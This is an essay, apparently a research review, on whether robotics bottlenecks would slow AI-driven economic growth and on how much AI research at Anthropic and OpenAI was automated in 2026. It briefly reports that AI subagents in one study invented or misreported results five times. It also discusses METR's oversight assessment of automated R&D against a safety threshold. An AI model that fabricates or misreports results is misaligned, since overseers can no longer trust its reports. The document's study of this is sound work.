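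Binder's slower start is more believable because he works out which industries have to expand first. It is also closer to a separate estimate by Epoch AI, which he uses as a check. Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year in 2030 if demand surges, and that production of established types of robot can double every 10 to 16 months. At that rate, going from 10 million a year to Shulman's billion would take 5.5 to 9 years. Shulman would reply that advanced AI will invent better ways to make robots, a possibility Binder deliberately leaves out.

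Other estimates include some of those improvements. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for production methods that use more labour, which robots would make cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates how fast robots could multiply if they paid for their own expansion and building factories took no extra time. It also cites living things as evidence of what is possible, such as duckweed, which can double its mass in under two days.

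| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI industrial explosion part 2* | 4.3 years, then 2.3 years | Full automation of today's US economy, current technology |
| Binder | About a year | An automated economy that already makes the right mix of goods |
| Dwarkesh Podcast (Shulman) | Under a year, then months | Converted car factories and much cheaper production |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | 4 to 8 months | Production redesigned for robots |
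| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Possibly months | Factory construction isn't the limit |
| Davidson and MacAskill | Possibly a week | Very advanced technology |

The weekly figure is by far the most speculative. Duckweed grows in water that already contains its nutrients, but a robot economy has to mine and refine its materials. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a useful check, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. If solar farms take months to do that, an economy that runs on them can't double every week.

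All of Binder's estimates start from the day AI and robots can do every job. A long stall in robotics would delay that day but wouldn't change how fast growth could be afterwards.

### Growth models in which physical work sets the pace

Many economists expect much slower growth because some tasks will resist automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and Tonetti (2026) calls these tasks weak links. In a simple version with two tasks, output is

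1 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task that get done. If both equal 1, output is 0.5. With an unlimited amount of a, output rises only to 1. It can go higher only if b rises too, for instance because people who used to do the first task move to the second.

Jones and Tonetti fit a much more detailed model to US data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti also found that if people always do a small set of tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people become more productive.

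The history Jones and Tonetti describe supports the idea of weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement", and warn that their numbers may change. It is harder to know whether the past is a good guide, since no earlier machine could learn new jobs as people do.

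The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Proponents of an industrial explosion think AI and robots will remove them all. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital reproduce itself and finds that growth typically speeds up. Binder concludes that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

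Some models explicitly treat physical work as the bottleneck. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a Transformer article by a neuroscientist and a labour economist, describes a model that separates intelligence from physical work. If each needs the other, adding more AI to the same physical capacity brings smaller and smaller gains.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Until then, people doing physical work still earn about half of all income.

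Those dates depend almost entirely on the assumptions that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and that the world's AI computing grows by only 22% a year. If computing doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 81 years to 23. The starting point is also much too low. The model assumes that the whole world can do 10^22 calculations in 2025, but Binder's figures imply that a single server with eight AI chips can do about 95 times that in a year. The example shows how a hard physical problem could delay full automation, but it isn't a usable forecast.

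More generally, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an economy can grow a great deal before bottlenecks stop it. His example is farming, which went from most of the economy to very little of it as machines made food cheap, while people became hundreds of times richer. If the work that AI can't speed up goes from 1% of the economy to 99%, everything else must have grown enormously by then. He accepts that without robots, growth would eventually stop once every worker was doing physical work for an AI, but he argues that the economy would already be far larger at that point.

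### Chips, memory and electricity

An intelligence explosion needs AI chips, and an economy can double its output of steel and trucks without doubling its output of those chips. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because nobody knows whether extra spending can rapidly expand such a complex industry. The commenter also thinks chips may soon limit AI more than money or energy does.

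Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that companies can make up for long waits by expanding the industry further. But he admits that his method could miss a bottleneck inside a larger sector. That is a serious weakness here, because the tables record whole industries and wouldn't show a shortage of one kind of lithography machine. Another commenter suggests that advanced lithography may be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chip is not. In that case, factories might have plenty of chips for robot motors while AI companies waited for processors.

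Binder also assumes that AI will need about as much computing as a human brain. One server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then replace more than a hundred workers. If AI needs a thousand times as much computing, replacing one worker would take about eight servers, and chips would be a far more serious limit. He expects costs to fall quickly enough to make this limit temporary.

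AI processors are useless without enough fast memory, which is made in separate fabs. One of Binder's readers cites memory as a good example of what happens when demand outruns supply. Robots could help build and equip new memory fabs, but they would add little to the output of existing ones, where machines already do most of the work.

New fabs are slow to arrive partly because companies are cautious about demand. Shulman says TSMC and ASML expand much more slowly than they could because a fab is a ruinous investment if demand falls. Other makers of complex products, he says, have grown 30% to 50% a year for many years, doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. In 2023, TSMC got 6% of its revenue from AI chips and expected that share to reach only the teens within five years. Better robots wouldn't make a company more confident about demand, though firm orders would.

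**Electricity.** A server with eight AI chips uses about 12 kilowatts, so a million such servers need 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Binder finds that energy is the slowest to expand of the industries that matter most for growth, because power stations need so much equipment. Making labour free shortens the first doubling only from 4.3 years to 4.1, before he allows for construction delays. Running equipment almost nonstop shortens it to 2.4 years, and robots could help by working night shifts.

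A robotics stall may matter less in the early rounds of the chip-production loop than the economy-wide ceilings suggest. Chipmaking employs only a small share of the world's workers, so it could expand many times over by drawing people from other jobs before the world ran short of workers. AI coaching would make it easier for them to switch. The labor shortage would become serious only when the mines, power stations and equipment makers that supply chipmaking also had to grow many times over.

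## Whether advanced AI would end the robotics stall

Many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that good robots would follow soon after AI became good at research. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that these accounts rarely specify which problems the AI would have to solve. It describes three: robots have little data to learn from, trials on real machines are slow and costly, and robot hands lack the strength and touch of human ones. AI could help with all of them, but the article argues that better hands will still require people to build and test many prototypes.

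### Scarce data and costly trials

Language models learn from an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of physical work. Researchers have tried to create one by teleoperating robots, by having people do tasks with robot grippers, and by letting robots practise around the clock, as Google did in an "arm farm" it later closed. Simulation can supply more practice, though Inference Magazine expects it to help much more with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control.

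Robots that collect their own data still need a lot of human help. *So You Think You Can Scale Up* (2024) tested this approach on realistic tasks and found many of the same scaling problems as in earlier methods, because people still had to set up the environment and supervise the robot.

Physical trials also take time. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for robots, 180 real trials took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each, including the time to put the objects back. At that pace, one robot working nonstop would need more than two years to run a million trials. A thousand robots could finish in 19 hours, but they would need a thousand people to reset the objects. A company with enough money can therefore collect robot data quickly, although each trial costs far more than a failed attempt at a maths problem.

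### Hands and prototypes

An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. Inference Magazine cites 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the world's most advanced five-fingered robotic hand. The difference in touch is much larger. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the magazine's two examples of robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors.

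ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for several attempts to improve this hardware. One group is developing an electronic skin that conducts more electricity when something presses on it. Others are working on artificial muscles, because small electric motors waste more of their power as heat. Another project replaces gearboxes with arrangements of magnets.

AI could suggest materials for parts such as a robot's skin and decide where to put the sensors. But simulation is a poor substitute for testing whether the skin survives a month of heavy use. Engineers can test a hundred materials in the same month, but the delays add up when each design depends on the results of the last test. Inference Magazine accepts that good AI would need fewer rounds of testing, and says the key question is how much of the work simulation can replace.

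Some robot parts have improved because they failed in use. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile of the American robot maker Figure, reports that the company redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, because of problems with them in robots at a BMW factory. The new model also has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

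The magazine's figures may therefore understate what current robots can do. The company 1X says its home robot, NEO, can carry 25 kg and lift 70 kg (SlashGear, *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*). These figures are for the whole robot, so they aren't directly comparable with what a single hand can hold. NEO's hands also have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable software before it can do everyday chores.

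### AI as the pilot

A reader of Inference Magazine replies that after an intelligence explosion, "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, the reader argues, so AI that couldn't do the same wouldn't be the product of a true intelligence explosion. On this view, AI can operate existing robots directly, without inventing a better robot or spending years training a special program, and every robot becomes at least as useful as it is with a human pilot.

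Whether advanced AI would end the robotics stall depends largely on what counts as an intelligence explosion. A software-only explosion could produce AI that is superb at AI research but slow or clumsy at controlling a robot arm. Piloting a robot requires quick reactions, and language models are much less capable when they have to answer without reasoning first. But general ability does seem to help with robots, judging by the benchmark results in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*.

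Teleoperation also tests what is holding robots back. If a person can do a task through a robot and AI can't with the same robot, the hardware is good enough and control is the problem. If both fail, the hardware may be the problem, though the person may also have had poor controls or a poor view.

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on 18 real tasks, using three kinds of two-armed robot. They tested ten policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The best policy on the real tasks was π0.5, a widely used model for controlling robots. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same model in *SAPS* for a similar comparison with a single arm.

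| Test | Human pilot | Best AI policy tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 real tasks, expert pilots | 100% | 12.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| 42 simulated tasks, expert pilots | 76.0% | 8.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Moving a marker off a plate, expert pilot | 100% | 50% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Closing a drawer, expert pilot | 100% | 25% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Opening a cabinet, expert pilot | 100% | 5% | Zhou and colleagues |
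| Two real tasks, 13 volunteers watching by webcam | 34.5% | 8.3% | Zhou and colleagues |

On the 18 real tasks, π0.5 stacked bowls in six out of ten attempts, but it never managed to plug in a charger, hang up mugs or put the cap on a pen. The pilots did all of these every time with the same arms, so the arms' strength and touch can't explain the failures. In a simulated task with a key, many policies failed to line the key up but still made the motion of inserting it, whereas a person would notice and try again.

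But the perfect score doesn't show that hardware rarely matters. The pilots had also recorded the demonstrations that the policies learned from, so people could already do these tasks by teleoperation. A fair estimate of how often hardware is the limit would start from a random sample of physical jobs, including those that need a strong or sensitive hand. Each pilot also had more than 1,500 hours of practice, far more than the few hours the reader had in mind.

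The volunteers' results show why a pilot's failure is weak evidence that the hardware is inadequate. After three minutes of practice, they succeeded only about a third of the time at stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. When they shared control with π0.5, stepping in only to correct it, they succeeded 77.4% of the time. The arm was the same in both cases, so most of the volunteers' failures came from how they controlled it.

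Poor controls also make pilots slow. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people using a robot to fold a towel took an average of 234 seconds with a virtual-reality system and 157 seconds with controls that warned and assisted them. The better controls cut the time by a third, but 157 seconds is still very long for one towel.

NEO was similarly slow in an early test by journalists. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot, which took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher (SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*). An AI running on the robot might be faster because it wouldn't have to work through a headset and a delayed video link. But it couldn't make the motors stronger or the body steadier, so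 some of the slowness would probably remain.

### Learning from people's work

Forethought thinks AI could soon learn physical jobs even if it had learned nothing about them during a software explosion. It argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. The way people learn evolved when they lived by hunting, but it also lets them learn string theory.

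AI that discovered a better learning algorithm on digital tasks could apply it to physical ones. It could test whether a method transfers by developing it on code and mathematics, then trying it on video games, accounting software and a few real-world tasks.

The algorithm would still need examples of each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people per job wear cameras on their heads and record their screens for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience. Skills that only one person in a company has would take longer to learn, because AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

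The Transformer did transfer to robots, but robots that use it still fail most of Chen and colleagues' tasks, so the example is less reassuring than it first appears. An algorithm can work in a new domain and still need far more training examples than anyone has. Forethought's plan therefore depends on AI finding a method that learns from about as few examples as a person does, and a software explosion might not produce one quickly.

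Video also leaves out information that a robot needs, such as how hard a worker squeezes. Researchers have begun to record touch as well. *TouchBridge* (2026) trained a robot on 60 demonstrations per task from people wearing a recording device with touch sensors. The robot succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when it learned from the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. Each demonstration took about 12 seconds to record with the wearable device and 82 seconds by teleoperation. On two tasks in *Pixel* (2026), a robot trained only on recordings from people wearing sensors got 85% of the way through the task on average. Adding data from the robot itself raised this to 94%.

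Figure's *Project Go-Big* claims that a humanoid learned to find its way around cluttered homes using only video of people. Walking to a kitchen table depends much less on touch than folding a shirt does, so this is weaker evidence about what robots can learn to do with their hands. But together these results suggest that data on many simple tasks will soon be much cheaper to collect, even with today's learning algorithms.

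Companies might refuse to let AI developers record their workers, since the resulting AI could help their competitors. Forethought expects most companies to agree eventually, either for a very high price or on condition that the AI works only for them, and expects competition to put pressure on those that hold out. Similarly, 1X wants data from the first owners of its home robot, NEO, but lets them decline to share it.

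### Robots outside the laboratory

Robots are still much worse in unfamiliar places than in the settings they trained in. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots. One of the leading ones completed 80.2% of the tasks it had trained on but 25.2% of new tasks. In new surroundings, the best average was 15.5%. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, changing the background, lighting and clutter cut the leading policy's score on one group of tasks from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2.

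In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. None could deal with an object that had gone out of sight, because the policies couldn't use earlier observations, and better robot hands wouldn't fix that. Policies with quite different designs failed in much the same ways, so a new design alone may not solve the problem.

Training a robot on the particular task makes a large difference. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a policy trained on demonstrations of six real-world tasks succeeded at them 81.9% of the time when researchers moved the objects or changed the lighting or background. Under the same conditions, π0.5 scored about 66%, far above its 12.8% in Chen and colleagues' tests. In one simulated kitchen, it completed 91% of short tasks, while a human pilot given three times as long for each completed 87%. A robot's success rate therefore means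 little without a description of the task and the training.

The best result for unfamiliar homes is a claim by the company Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's statement that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, counting only fully completed tasks. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. If the claim is right, the recordings made a very large difference on the same hardware, though a household robot that fails nearly half the time still needs somebody to watch it.

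1X's robot NEO didn't complete a single task without a human pilot when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it, SlashGear notes. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says NEO probably can't handle any task longer than 30 seconds alone. For harder chores, owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee takes over, and the company uses these sessions to train the robot.

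Robots have an easier job in factories because the same parts arrive in the same place all day. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports several companies' own figures. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one kind of fabric and product. Another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If those tasks were a fair sample, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.13%, which is close to three nines (99.9%) of reliability. The same model taps a hole in a seat-belt part in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a worker.

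Each of these robots works at a single station. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoid robots can't yet run a whole production flow without people. A robot can therefore be very reliable at one narrow task years before it can replace a worker who does twenty tasks.

Robots that move between stations are usually slower than people. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, admits that its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and a person has to change its hands for different tasks. Jacobs adds in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that most humanoids in Chinese factories are still in pilot projects. BMW's head of logistics says Figure's robots are also "still slower than humans" (AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*).

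Slow robots can still be worth buying. A robot that worked around the clock at 30% to 50% of human speed would do 0.9 to 1.5 times as much work per day as a person on an eight-hour shift, if it rarely broke down. UBTech delivered 500 robots in 2025, planned to make 10,000 in 2026, and aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. Sacra reports that Figure now has 40 of its newer robots at the BMW plant, where an earlier model helped build more than 30,000 cars. These fleets are tiny compared with the workforce they might replace, and planned production may not turn into working robots.

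### How much is software, and how long the rest would take

For simple handling tasks, most of the stall is in software. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, the best policy fell 91 percentage points short of perfect, and human pilots controlling the same simulated robots made up 67 of those points. At least 73% of the shortfall was therefore in control, and on the real tasks all of it was. METR found that AI was improving faster at controlling a simulated robot arm than at driving, which also suggests that this part of the stall needn't last as long as the one in driving.

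Hardware matters more for speed and for work that needs a strong, sensitive hand. Nobody has measured how much physical work needs either, and the teleoperation studies mostly leave such work out. But they show that many tasks need much less than a human hand. Zhou and colleagues' pilot opened a cabinet and closed a drawer with a gripper that could only open and shut. Repairing a watch or aligning a lens would be hard with such a gripper.

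The two sides' assumptions lead to quite different delays. If AI became as good as an expert pilot, existing robots could do the simpler tasks almost as soon as their owners installed the software, though there wouldn't be many robots at first. On Forethought's assumptions, recording each job would take about four months, and AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. That estimate doesn't include the time companies would need to make enough capable robots.

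Inference Magazine gives no date, but an example shows how prototypes could add years. If engineers need ten successive versions to develop a hand as good as a person's, and each version takes two months to build and one to test, the work takes two and a half years. If AI halves the number of versions, it takes 15 months. Building a factory to make the new hands might take another one to two years, for a total of about 2 to 4.5 years. Faster thinking alone wouldn't shorten the building or testing. Another of the magazine's readers expects people to do most of this physical work at first, with robots gradually taking over as they improve.

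Forethought's timetable is plausible for sorting, carrying and loading if the AI can react quickly and learn from a modest number of examples. The slower timetable is more plausible for jobs that require dexterity. Factories could automate some of those jobs sooner by redesigning them for simpler grippers, but assembling and aligning the machines that make advanced chips would probably be among the last jobs to be automated.

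## How far AI research itself has been automated

AI research doesn't require robots, so it could be automated well before factory work is. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outside researchers tested AI agents on real research questions. Agents were very good at writing code and running experiments with a fixed goal, but much worse at deciding what to do when an idea fails.

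### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and estimates each month how much of it Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

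Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. According to the website Globaia, its share then rose every month, to 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. By then AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but none of it had reached level 5.

Claude models make these ratings using Slack messages and other internal records. Their ratings matched those of Anthropic staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Agreement within one level isn't very reassuring, because the 26% depends entirely on where the rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. The exact share is therefore uncertain, though rating errors are unlikely to have produced the whole rise.

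Even if the 26% figure were exact, it wouldn't imply a large speedup. If it were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and AI do together, or from extra work that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

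These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake still adds a full day to the total. OpenAI's data on results are more informative. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, since the definition of an intern allows for human direction. But a system that needs human help with most of the half-day and full-day tasks it completes is still far from being able to do research alone.

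### Code and experiments with a fixed goal

Engineering is the most automated part of AI research. Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. They also report an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but warn that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had made them. Such work is useful, but it doesn't speed up development of the next model by four years.

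People also have to check the code Claude writes, and Favaro and Clark say this review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has an automated reviewer too. Judging by a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site.

AI models have improved even faster at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

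Favaro and Clark caution that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't get 52 times faster. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because it gives the time a person needs for a modest improvement but not how much they could improve the code in a month. The comparison between models is the most useful, since both started from the same code.

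In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison favors the agents, since 800 hours is roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

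A program can score performance on all of these tasks, as it could for Go and protein prediction, and progress on them shows no sign of stalling.

### Two research questions without a score

Researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

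Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, graphics chips for experiments and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Apart from one bug in the software that ran them, they didn't get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering before the test had expected them to.

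Both papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The reviewers found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the agents struggled once those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped those that failed and moved on to less ambitious ideas. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the other project rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

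The agents also failed to use good advice from an AI reviewer, which read their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer noticed many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among lots of minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers. However, both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

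The result calls for caution because the sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor helped run the study, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team published the reviews and logs so that others can check its interpretation.

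A shortage of resources is a less convincing explanation. The original papers took months and far more computing, but both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding software, the new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a large test of the best one. It did find a realistic dataset, which the first agents had mostly failed to do, but it made no new contribution either.

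Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents in the main results. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

### Whether judgement is improving

Favaro and Clark describe an Anthropic test of judgement based on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

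That gain of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so it is probably real but could be small. The test also favors the AI, because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments when the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

If a research team always followed Claude's suggestions, with success rates of 64% on the person's wrong turns and 20% on other decisions, Claude would beat the person more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the person's decisions were wrong turns. A good researcher presumably makes fewer wrong turns than that. Claude could still help a lot as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to follow it.

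Companies rarely let AI make the larger decisions. In OpenAI's data, researchers used agents more in August than in January for every kind of research work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Epoch AI's June 2026 map of 62 research tasks, which Globaia reproduces, shows a similar pattern. AI typically leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs. It only helps people think when they choose what to work on, divide up the computing power and decide what to release.

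Epoch AI calls its ratings best guesses, and they describe how companies usually work, not the most that AI could do. A company may want a person to approve a training run that uses a large share of its chips even if AI's advice is as good as a person's. Some of this gap could therefore be a deployment stall, but the results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI's judgement is worse than people's.

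### From faster work to faster progress

None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there throughout. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

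METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change.

Anthropic had already published lower estimates in the documents that accompany its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate for Haiku 5.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mentions an earlier one for Opus 5.5.

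| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, index scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, index scores of all companies' models | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Globaia |

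The figure for all companies, 1.4, is the most important reason to doubt the headline number. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, part of its acceleration was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

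METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calculates from METR's two numbers that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

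In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A central estimate of 1.7 fits that statement. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence therefore no longer supports a confident claim that the speedup is below two, but it doesn't establish that AI has doubled the pace.

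Staff estimates are much higher. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, the estimate in informal Slack polls was about twelve times as much with the best internal model. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

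Even if the answers are accurate, a large rise in output could come with a much smaller rise in the speed of the company's research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes people 12 times as fast at some of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast if the accelerated work had previously taken up about 45% of the time. If AI makes people only four times as fast at that work, the share would be about 55%. The rest of the time might go to waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to do next.

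Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of what was removed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a motive to look fast, but its safety policy also gave it a motive to stay under its own threshold. METR took no payment for the work, and its conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's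 own figures.

### Looking for a stall

A capability stall takes years, and AI agents have been running research code by themselves only since about 2025. In driving, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car several years before Waymo offered the public a driverless service. No part of AI research has had that long to stall, so the evidence can show only which parts are most likely to stall.

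| Part of research | Best sign of progress | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|
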